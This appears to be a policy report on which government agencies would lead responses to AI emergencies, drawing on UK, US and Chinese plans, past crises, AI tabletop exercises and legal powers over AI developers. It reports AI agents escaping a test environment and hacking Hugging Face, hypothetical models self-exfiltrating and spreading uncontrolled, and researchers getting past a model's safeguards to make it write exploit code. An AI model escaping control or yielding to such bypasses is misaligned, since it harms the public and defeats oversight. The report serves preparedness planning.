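The Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023) names a lead for 46 types of emergency, from drought to industrial action. Neither AI nor cyberattacks have their own entry. In a cyberattack, the department responsible for the disrupted service leads. The table shows who would probably lead in some AI emergencies.

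| What the AI emergency looks like | Nearest entry on the list | Lead for the response in England |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers disable banks | Disruption of financial services | Treasury |
| Hackers cut off electricity | Disruption of electricity, gas and fuel | Energy department |
| Hackers bring down phone networks | Disruption of telecommunications | Science department, abolished in July 2026 |
| Someone releases an engineered pathogen on purpose | Malicious biological release | Home Office |
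| An engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Infectious human disease | Health department |
| A model is stolen or escapes control, with nothing yet disrupted | None | Cabinet Office, until the government confirms a lead |

The Cabinet Office left a few risks off the list on national security grounds, so AI could have a secret entry, but that would not help a company trying to work out whom to call.

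When the list doesn't name a lead, the usual lead is the department responsible for policy on the subject. For AI that was the science department until Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke it up. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop reports that AI went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and to the Cabinet Office, and digital government to the culture department. Dunlop considers the change a mistake and urges Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities, because the AI minister now works across two departments. The comment is mainly about the use of AI in public services, but unclear responsibilities would matter more in an emergency.

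Responsibility for cybersecurity within government has also moved. In June 2025 it passed from the Cabinet Office to the Government Digital Service, then part of the science department, according to Cyber Exchange's *DSIT Assumes Responsibility for Government and Public Sector Cyber Security*. The service moved to the culture department thirteen months later and presumably took the responsibility with it.

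On November 26, 2026, the Cabinet Office updated the web page that holds the list, removing an older guide to what a lead department does and how to do it well. The page gives no reason for the removal and offers no replacement. The removal may be simple tidying, since the UK Government had promised a new set of "Lead Government Department Expectations" by the end of 2025 in its *Module 1 Implementation Update*, part of its response to the COVID-19 inquiry. The list itself has not changed since August 2023, so the gap on AI remains.

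In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister and now the AI minister, replied the next month without naming a lead agency or a coordination mechanism. He described research at the AI Security Institute and a £27 million fund for alignment projects, according to Parallel Parliament. In July Burnham set up an AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former science minister. The taskforce reports to the prime minister and took over the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026).

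Four days after the list's page changed, the Prime Minister's Office announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. A committee of that rank could decide within an hour which department leads, if its members had agreed beforehand to use it that way. But committees do not run operations, and Britain went through several in 2020 without making it much clearer who was in charge.

Britain also relies on lead departments less in the largest emergencies than the list suggests. In January 2025 the government told the COVID-19 inquiry that it would keep lead departments even for catastrophic risks but expected the Cabinet Office to "provide leadership" in responding to them, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. The handbook that resulted, the Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book*, describes three levels of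 response: one run locally, one run by a lead department, and one run through COBR, the emergency committee. The worst AI emergencies would go straight to the center of government, whatever their type.

### Three leads for one cyberattack

Presidential Policy Directive 41, the American model for cyberattacks, divides the response by task. The FBI pursues the attacker, Homeland Security (now through CISA) helps the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence handles the intelligence. All three start at once, so nobody has to decide first whether the event is mainly a crime or mainly a technical failure. The agencies can form a joint body, called a Unified Coordination Group, to coordinate operations.

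They did so in December 2020, after the SolarWinds hack, with the NSA in support. None of the three agencies outranked the others. In February 2021 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Marco Rubio, complained that the response was disorganized and asked for one clear leader. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was already leading the response. The three agencies kept their tasks, but the president's staff had the overall lead.

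The directive is probably still in force. The first Trump administration relied on it for SolarWinds, and in November 2025 the Center for a New American Security described the policy group the directive set up as meeting regularly. A presidential directive lasts until a president withdraws it, but a president can do that without telling the public.

The directive would work reasonably well for a stolen model, but badly when a developer finds that its own new model is dangerous. In that case the FBI has no attacker to investigate, and none of the three leads has the authority to make the most urgent decision, which is whether to stop the model.

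### China's general emergency system

China has gone further than Britain or the United States in writing AI into its ordinary emergency plans. A national plan issued in February 2025 mentions AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as a subject for monitoring and prevention (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

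Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, applied the same phases to generative AI in a non-binding guide for providers. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and it recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. A Chinese official who has handled a flood or a chemical leak would recognize the procedure, which is an advantage over a plan that exists only for AI.

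The national plan is less clear about where an AI emergency belongs. It sorts emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security events (text in Zhengzhou Daily, 2025). Cyber and data security incidents count as accidents, but the definitions don't mention AI. An AI-designed pathogen could therefore be a public health event, or a public security event if terrorists released it. The plan acknowledges that the categories often overlap, coincide or set one another off, and directs officials to analyze each case and coordinate the response. That is sensible, but the plan doesn't specify when one ministry should give way to another.

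The plan calls for unified command, then divides responsibility by the type and severity of the emergency, but mainly by place. A dispute between ministries should go up to leaders who can give orders to all of them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how quickly that would happen in an AI emergency.

In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators restricted it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, the national computer emergency team warned that it might delete emails and business data, and the industry ministry warned through its database of software flaws that attackers could take it over. These bodies all acted in roughly the same direction, but the stakes were too low to show what would happen if they had disagreed.

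Chinese officials don't seem to think the job is finished. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the country to quickly build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The same month, TC260 warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that dangers in cyberspace were spreading into the physical world.

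### Emergencies that don't stay in one category

That kind of spread is the biggest problem with naming a lead for each category. Mengesha (2026), the lead author of the planning study, points out in an earlier paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that AI harms often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or an outbreak. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biology laboratory. A model might copy itself out of its developer's computers but then fail to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the danger was.

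When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the event was both a cyberattack on Hugging Face and a small loss of control for OpenAI. If each kind of emergency had its own lead agency, the two companies could have reported the event to different agencies, each with only some of the facts.

An ordinary cyberattack can also turn into a different kind of emergency. In May 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down and called the FBI, which brought in CISA. Within days, drivers were lining up for gasoline, and the White House put the Energy Department in charge of the federal response. That was a reasonable choice, but no rule had assigned the department that role in advance. The Transportation Security Administration, part of Homeland Security, oversaw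 pipeline security.

The cause of an emergency may also be unknown at the start. Under the British list, the health department leads on a laboratory accident and the Home Office leads on a deliberate release, but patients would have the same symptoms in both cases. In October 2001 the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, suggested that the first victim of the anthrax letters might have drunk from a contaminated stream. Within days the case was a criminal investigation. The problem is worse with AI, because investigators might need weeks to find out whether a person told a model to attack something or the model did it unprompted.

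Responsibility for a stolen model could pass through several lead agencies in a month. On the first day, the theft is a case for the FBI. If the thieves then use the model to work on a pathogen, health officials and the national laboratories have a stronger claim to lead. If the thieves lose control of a copy, somebody has to organize a shutdown across networks and perhaps across borders. Britain plans for one handover, from the environment department during a flood to the housing department afterward, but everyone can see when a flood has ended. A single handover in March 2020 confused FEMA's staff for weeks, and a stolen model might require two or three, with no obvious time to make them.

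Agencies would also have reasons to argue over an emergency's category, since it could bring them money and access to the companies, or blame if things are going badly. The weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies found in 2026 could belong to the NSA as a matter of intelligence, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology as a matter of standards, or to CISA as a matter of defending networks. If one label leads to a regulator that can issue subpoenas and another to an agency that offers free help, a company's lawyer will also weigh that difference when choosing how to label the problem.

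### Someone to decide, and a lead until they do

Supporters of separate leads can answer most of this by proposing that one official decide which kind of emergency it is and that a default agency lead until then.

Britain already has both rules. When it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice. Until the government confirms a lead, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response and leads it where necessary. According to the list, this should happen "in rare cases", but with AI it could be normal. Since July the Cabinet Office has also shared responsibility for AI policy, so it might have to advise the prime minister on whether to make it the lead. The United States has no default lead while the president or the agencies choose.

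The official who names the lead should have a deadline measured in hours. The official could choose based on what the response needs first, because that is usually clear before the cause is. If the first need is to cut off a data center, the lead should be whoever can get that done, even if it is still unclear whether a hacker or the model caused the emergency. Once named, a lead should keep the job until the same official transfers it in writing. Agencies that lose the lead should carry on with their own tasks, as they do under Directive 41.

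Governments can also find some of the disputes early. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for a set of scenarios. If two agencies both planned to take charge of an escaped model, or neither did, officials would find out before an emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents are another useful precedent, because they let countries compare events without first arguing over definitions. An AI version would be cruder, because experts cannot yet measure how dangerous a model is with nearly the same confidence.

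The two rules make the idea workable, but they could in effect turn it into a choice of a single lead. If many serious AI emergencies are mixed, unclear or fast, the default agency will lead most of them in the hours that matter. The government would then have to choose that agency as carefully as if there were no list, because the default lead would mostly use the list to decide whom to call first.

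## Would a lead named in advance keep the role?

Choosing a lead agency carefully achieves little if the president replaces it within weeks, as happened to HHS in 2020. In five other US crises, the White House usually took over the main decisions but seldom moved management of the response from one agency to another, which suggests that 2020 was only partly typical.

### Five other crises

The federal flu plan of 2006 put the health secretary in charge of the medical response and had the homeland security secretary coordinate everything else. When the H1N1 flu virus reached the United States in April 2009, the Senate had not yet confirmed Kathleen Sebelius as health secretary, so Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano gave many of the early briefings. Within weeks HHS and the CDC were doing the work, and John Brennan, the White House homeland security adviser, was coordinating it. HHS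 kept its lead through an embarrassing vaccine shortage. Officials had forecast 120 million doses by mid-October and had fewer than 30 million by the end of the month. President Obama declared a national emergency that October, but only to relax rules for crowded hospitals. The CDC put American deaths in the first year at about 12,500, far fewer than feared, and the mildness of the virus probably protected HHS more than the plan did.

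The plan for oil spills at sea puts a Coast Guard officer in charge. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, that officer was Rear Admiral Mary Landry. On May 1 Thad Allen, then the head of the Coast Guard, became National Incident Commander. The plan allowed for this appointment once officials had declared a spill of national significance, and the Coast Guard had run a national exercise on a large spill the month before. Oil flowed for 87 days, state politicians complained that help was slow, and President Obama devoted his first Oval Office address to the spill. But he left Allen in place, even after Allen retired from the Coast Guard.

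In 2014 the CDC led the Ebola response at home, and the US Agency for International Development led it in West Africa. On September 30 a Dallas hospital confirmed Ebola in Thomas Eric Duncan, a traveler from Liberia. Two of the nurses who treated him caught it, and the CDC had let one of them take a commercial flight with a slightly raised temperature. On October 17, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, Obama made Ron Klain the White House Ebola coordinator. Klain had no medical training but had been chief of staff to two vice presidents. He had a small staff and reported to Obama's national security and homeland security advisers. The CDC went on handling the disease while Klain pushed departments to agree, helped win $5.4 billion from Congress and oversaw the naming of about 35 hospitals ready to treat Ebola patients. He left in February 2015. Doctors had diagnosed only four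 cases on American soil, so the arrangement never faced a large epidemic at home.

The three agencies that shared the lead after the SolarWinds hack kept working through a change of president. The White House did not publicly identify its overall lead for two months, until it responded to senators' complaints by pointing to Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser. She soon told the public that the hack had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The White House stood down the agencies' joint group in April.

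The lead changed fastest after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. Colonial closed the pipeline on May 7, 2021, and within about four days the White House had put the Energy Department in charge, because the public's problem was now a gasoline shortage. Other departments relaxed fuel standards and limits on truck drivers' hours. Colonial restarted the pipeline on May 12, and later that month the Transportation Security Administration issued its first binding cybersecurity rules for pipelines.

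| Crisis | Lead in the plans | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | HHS for medicine, Homeland Security overall | HHS became the main lead, under White House coordination | First weeks |
| Gulf oil spill, 2010 | Coast Guard | A more senior Coast Guard officer took over | Day 11 |
| Ebola, 2014 | CDC at home | A White House coordinator joined above it | Day 17 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | HHS | The vice president took over, then FEMA ran operations | After four and seven weeks |
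| SolarWinds, 2020–21 | FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office | A White House official took the overall lead | About two months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | FBI and CISA for the attack | Energy Department took over | About day 4 |

Only two of the six responses moved to a different operating agency, and in the Colonial case no plan had clearly covered a fuel shortage caused by hackers. The White House role grew in nearly all of them. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, three of them happened under one president, and someone else could reasonably classify SolarWinds or the flu pandemic differently. The list also leaves out routine disasters. FEMA leads the federal response to dozens of storms, floods and fires a year and hardly ever loses the job. Displacement is therefore rare across all emergencies but common in unfamiliar ones that dominate the news, and an AI emergency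 would be one of these.

### What makes presidents step in

The best explanation for the changes is that the crises spread across departments. The FBI and CISA could not supply gasoline, and HHS could not reopen schools or charter cargo planes. In 2009 the work stayed mostly medical, which suited HHS. The oil spill affected fishing, tourism and energy policy, but the Coast Guard already had a plan that set out other agencies' roles.

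A visible failure also hurts a lead, especially in the first weeks. Klain's appointment followed the infections in Dallas, and HHS lost influence in 2020 after the CDC's faulty test. In 2005 the government replaced FEMA's director, Michael Brown, with Allen, then a vice admiral, as head of the Gulf Coast response 11 days after Hurricane Katrina came ashore. The flu vaccine shortage of 2009 did HHS less harm, perhaps because it came six months in, when the department had already earned some trust.

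Political stakes matter more than the number of deaths. Obama appointed no coordinator like Klain for H1N1, which killed thousands of Americans, but he appointed Klain for Ebola, which had four US cases before an election. A lead can still keep the role when the stakes are high. Obama came under intense pressure over the oil spill and kept Allen. He took responsibility himself instead, and the plan had already provided a more senior commander.

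Duration is the weakest predictor of a change in lead. Most of the changes came within a month, and a long crisis tends to bring a different kind of change, as agencies tire or have to return to their usual work. FEMA handed some of its COVID-19 tasks back to HHS because hurricane season was starting. In its crisis handbook, the British Cabinet Office plans for this by assigning separate structures to the acute and enduring phases of an emergency, and it warns that a crisis can return to the acute phase.

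A serious AI emergency would probably meet the first three conditions. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Such an attack would involve several departments on the first day. Curi expected the public to turn on Trump as well as the companies, because he had been reluctant to regulate AI. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

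The White House would also be more involved at the outset than it was in 2020. By May 2026 it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The strongest responses need its approval in any case, since an agency head could not decide alone to shut down a region's power supply. Gruetzemacher argues that automatic circuit-breakers for accidents are politically easy enough to install now, but that escalating measures against a hostile AI system need a framework for authorizing them at the national security level.

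The effect of an early mistake is harder to predict. The methods for judging dangerous models are immature, so the first official assessment could easily be wrong. But an agency that had been open about its uncertainty might keep the lead after an error that would discredit one that had sounded sure. Telling the president beforehand how often such tests fail would help.

### Whether rehearsal helps

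HHS and the Coast Guard both rehearsed beforehand, but HHS lost the lead during COVID-19 while the Coast Guard kept it during the oil spill. The main difference was that the Coast Guard's plan had a working chain of command, and HHS's exercise showed that its plan lacked one.

Officials from Washington State, which had the first confirmed American COVID-19 case, gave a more detailed account at the National Academies workshop. Kathy Lofy, the former state health officer, was glad that the state had spent nearly ten years on guidelines for rationing scarce care. Hospitals agreed early that none would have to start rationing alone, and a new coordination center moved patients between them to keep that promise. But the state plan's group for making policy decisions was never really used. John Wiesman, then the state health secretary, said the consequences were so large that the governor and his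 team spent nearly a year working on them outside that group. Jeffrey Duchin, a public health official in Seattle, thought relationships had mattered more than plans.

The working-level arrangements stayed in place because the people who made them also carried them out, while the decision-making group lost its role to the elected official above it, much as HHS did. An exercise without the president's closest staff can prepare an agency to do its work, but it gives those staff no reason to leave the agency in charge.

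### The AI exercises so far

CISA held its exercise with AI companies on June 13, 2024, at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. It listed more than 50 experts, including staff from Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The FBI, the NSA, the Justice and Defense departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also took part. The published list did not include Google, Anthropic, or the Commerce and Energy departments. The group spent four hours working through a cyberattack involving an AI system and practicing sharing information. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, opened the event, and an FBI official closed it.

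CISA did not disclose what incident it simulated, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), but CISA official Clayton Romans told Axios that the exercise explored "threats we are seeing now". That was a sensible place to begin, and the exercise produced a playbook for reporting incidents, which CISA published in January 2025. However, the exercise did not cover a model with abilities that nobody had seen before. CISA led it, as the agency would expect to do in a cyberattack, and nothing published suggests that another body took over at any point.

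The exercises at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, come closest to the decisions a president's advisers would face. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Ten to 16 players act as members of the NSC's Principals Committee, the forum of cabinet secretaries that prepares decisions for the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The session lasts two hours and requires no preparation.

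In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and no one knows why.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks, and they could not do both. Smith and colleagues also report that the players doubted the government could shut down chosen systems quickly and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. The players did find some steps worth taking in either case,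 such as isolating possibly compromised data centers and protecting military communications.

The uncertainty about blame affects who leads. In the first turn, the Defense Department or the FBI would have a good claim to lead. By the second, whoever could coordinate a shutdown across networks and borders might have the best claim. A change of lead would probably happen in the week between the two turns, which the game skips. The format also settles who leads in advance, because the simulated national security adviser chairs the whole meeting.

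Seven of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former government principals, and another ten were current or former staff. The rest were analysts, and one run had no principals. The players included former deputy secretaries and some serving political appointees, a more senior group than most research exercises attract, but they were not the people who would fill those roles in a real emergency.

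RAND held 52 sessions in this format, covering nine scenarios, in about a year, according to Girven, who works on the series. They involved more than 1,400 hours of play, or roughly 13 people a session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the same simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which covers sessions on AI and biological threats, reports proposals for better disease surveillance and for monitoring how dangerous abilities spread. The number of sessions makes the findings about missing capabilities fairly credible. The sessions reveal much less about how a real president would behave, since a two-hour game has no voters, newspapers or rivals for the job.

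Serving officials took part in larger numbers in Europe. RAND's European arm, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, developed exercises for Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 to 20 senior officials in each country playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded model, for mass cyberattacks. Then a competitor released a similar model with few safeguards for anyone to download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

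Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model, and acting against a company the state had backed meant admitting a failure. The debate over thresholds matters for the lead because, in many governments, a different body takes charge once an incident becomes a national crisis.

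Other events in 2025 and 2026 covered parts of the problem:

- In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the think tank that held it jointly, calls the findings preliminary.
- On April 27, 2026, the US Army brought 14 executives to the Pentagon for half a day. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the aim as faster adoption of AI agents for cyber defense, so it was hardly an emergency drill.
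- The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, together with security experts to discuss loss of control and misuse. This was apparently a discussion without a simulated crisis.

Britain held its largest pandemic exercise after the COVID-19 inquiry recommended one, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The plan lists AI, along with its effects on jobs and trust, among the country's longer-term challenges, but mentions no national exercise on an AI emergency.

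No published account of an AI exercise lists a sitting cabinet secretary or minister among the players or describes players practicing a change of lead. Governments may have done both in secret. A June 2026 amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require classified and unclassified wargames on advanced AI. Stan's account of the Super Intelligence Force's first meeting mentions no exercise.

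Senior officials attend exercises when someone insists. Congress called for a series on terrorism in the late 1990s, and the government held four between 2000 and 2007 under the name TOPOFF, short for "top officials". Cabinet secretaries played themselves in some. An exercise for an AI emergency could involve them in the same way without a new agency or a decision about which agency should lead.

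### Strengthening the lead

To make the named lead harder to displace, the president could sign a written delegation before any emergency, telling other departments to follow the lead's requests within set limits. Congress could give the lead its own emergency fund, so that it need not negotiate payment with every department that helps. The lead's director could have a direct line to the president and practice for emergencies with the people around the president. Taiwan's health minister had most of these advantages in 2020 and kept command for more than two years.

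Letting the agency named in advance keep the lead suits a fast emergency, because any handover takes hours. It also gives the agency a reason to prepare. Officials who expect the White House to take over have little incentive to spend scarce money on an operations center, and companies will not build close relationships with an office they expect to be powerless.

A delegation does not bind the president who signed it. A law could make removing the lead slower and more public, but the Public Health Service Act did not keep HHS in the lead during COVID-19. Greater authority would help most if the lead were struggling to get other departments to act, and much less if the president had lost confidence in the lead or wanted the credit for handling the crisis.

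### Planning the handover

The other answer is to expect a change of lead and write it into the plan. Much of the damage in March 2020 came from surprise. Peter Gaynor told the National Academies workshop that no plan had anticipated FEMA's takeover. Christine Kosmos of the CDC concluded that planners could no longer rule out FEMA taking the lead in a health emergency.

Britain has gone furthest in this direction. Its handbook lists features that move an emergency from a lead department to the center of government: scale, complexity, context and outside scrutiny. Similar conditions preceded the lead agency's displacement in the American cases, but in Britain they now trigger a planned step instead of an improvised one. The features are still loosely defined, so officials could argue for a day about whether an event was complex enough, as the players in Europe argued about whether they had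 a crisis.

Better triggers would be facts that an official could check in minutes. The White House might take over the main decisions if the response needs orders to a third department, a second company is affected, a developer refuses to stop a model, or containment would cut off a public service. The agency could also ask the White House to take over.

American wildfire crews routinely hand over command. When a fire outgrows the local team, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on the fire, the crews and the plan, and they agree on a time for the change. Everyone on the fire then learns who is in charge. The land's owner usually gives the new team a written statement of its authority. A handover in an AI emergency would need to cover a few more items, such as which company staff have already spoken to the government, what the lead has promised them, and which tests the lead has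 run on the model. It would also need a rule for handing the role back, because a White House team will eventually turn to something else.

An announced handover could weaken the first lead from the beginning, since companies and departments may stall until the White House takes over. This problem would be greatest if the plan moved the whole response to a different agency. It would be smaller if only the few largest decisions moved up and the agency kept its staff, contacts and daily work, as the CDC did under Klain. A president could ignore the handover plan too, but a plan that matches what presidents usually do is more likely to be followed than one that depends on them standing aside.

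The American cases favor this arrangement over a strengthened lead alone. Strengthening the lead would still help, because the president has less reason to replace an agency that has money and authority, as Trump did when he brought in FEMA. When a model is spreading by the minute, however, the triggers should not apply until the agency has taken the first containment steps.

RAND's format could test this cheaply. One agency would lead the first turn, and a trigger would move the main decisions to the White House at the start of the second. Halfway through, the facilitator would stop the game and ask each player to write down who could order a data center disconnected. If the answers differed, the plan would need more work.

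## What a lead could order an AI company to do

A lead agency that keeps its role still has to deal with the company whose model prompted the alarm. A president can give an official authority over other departments by signing an order, but authority over a private company has to come from a law. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

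No federal law in force in December 2026 clearly lets an official order an American company to pause a model or withdraw it from American users. Officials have several indirect tools, and in June the Commerce Department used one to get two of the world's most capable models switched off for everyone within hours.

### The June export order

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, with heavy safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners who defend software against attack. That Friday at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to cut off access for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Gizmodo reported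 that Commerce gave it less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, argued that the technique could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic says that officials asked it to pause the release without explaining why (The Deep Dive, *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*). Anthropic later ran the exploit test on eight other models, including its own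 older ones and OpenAI's, and all eight could produce the same code.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the office that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public record does not show whether CAISI changed its view or the officials who sent the letter gave its view less weight than Kessler implied.

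Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a license to export something. The department had regularly used such letters to block sales of chips to China, but this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Kessler said it also did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. One cabinet secretary can therefore act in an evening, which is valuable in an emergency, but nobody has to check the secretary's reasoning first.

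The legal basis is doubtful. Export controls cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if they already covered it. Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the point.

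The controls fit a model's weights better than access to a running model, but the weights normally stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein notes that controlling the weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, who may include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans. A company that could verify nationality could have kept serving them, and companies now have a strong reason to build such checks. The next letter might then cut off only foreign nationals' access to a model.

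Commerce also used the order to bargain. On June 26 it restored some trusted American organizations' access to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether. In return, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

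The threat has remained since the order ended. On June 26 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such requests are now voluntary in name only. Kessler told Congress that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal", and in October Emil Michael, one of the leaders of the White House task force, threatened uncooperative laboratories with export controls (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). The power to impose those controls belongs to the commerce secretary, not Michael, and the secretary is not on the task force's published lists.

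### Production orders and emergency economic powers

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, gives the president powers over industry that executive orders delegate to department heads. Department heads can make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of others, steer scarce materials and facilities, and demand information about an industry. From January 2024, the Biden administration used the information power to make developers of major AI systems disclose their safety test results to the government (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the executive order behind that requirement on his first day back in office.

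The Defense Production Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute over how the military could use its models and raised the possibility of using the act (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The act suits demands like this one, which ask a company to do more rather than less. In an AI emergency, an official could use it to demand test results or to put the government first in line for a model that finds software flaws. A bold lawyer might argue that the act's power to direct the use of facilities also covers taking computers away from a dangerous training run. No court has considered that argument, and a company would have good grounds to fight it.

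The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the Treasury and other departments freeze assets and ban dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but only after the president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so similar sanctions could stop American companies from renting computers to someone who had stolen a model. The act works much less well against the model's developer. It exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and according to Harvard Law Review it is a shakier basis than export controls for the Commerce Department's action in June. No published order has used the act to restrict an American frontier model.

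An older and more drastic power comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president who proclaims a threat of war close facilities for wire communication. Lawyers have long argued about whether that covers the internet. Using this power to stop one model would also cut off the many other customers that share the data center's connections.

### Contracts, consumer law and promises

A contract gives the government power over what it buys. A department can stop using a model, refuse to renew or write conditions into the next agreement, but it cannot control the company's dealings with other customers. After the February dispute the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Rozenshtein calls the step legally dubious, and the company is still fighting it in court. The Pentagon also gave up some of its leverage, because it can no longer threaten to leave. Defense Secretary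 Pete Hegseth boasted in June that the department had thrown Anthropic out for good. The episode probably had more effect on other companies. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

The Federal Trade Commission, which has subpoenaed both companies, can ask a judge for an immediate injunction against an unfair or deceptive practice. In a 2021 settlement with the commission, the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. But the commission has to show harm to consumers or a false statement to them, which is hard when a model is still in the laboratory and has no customers.

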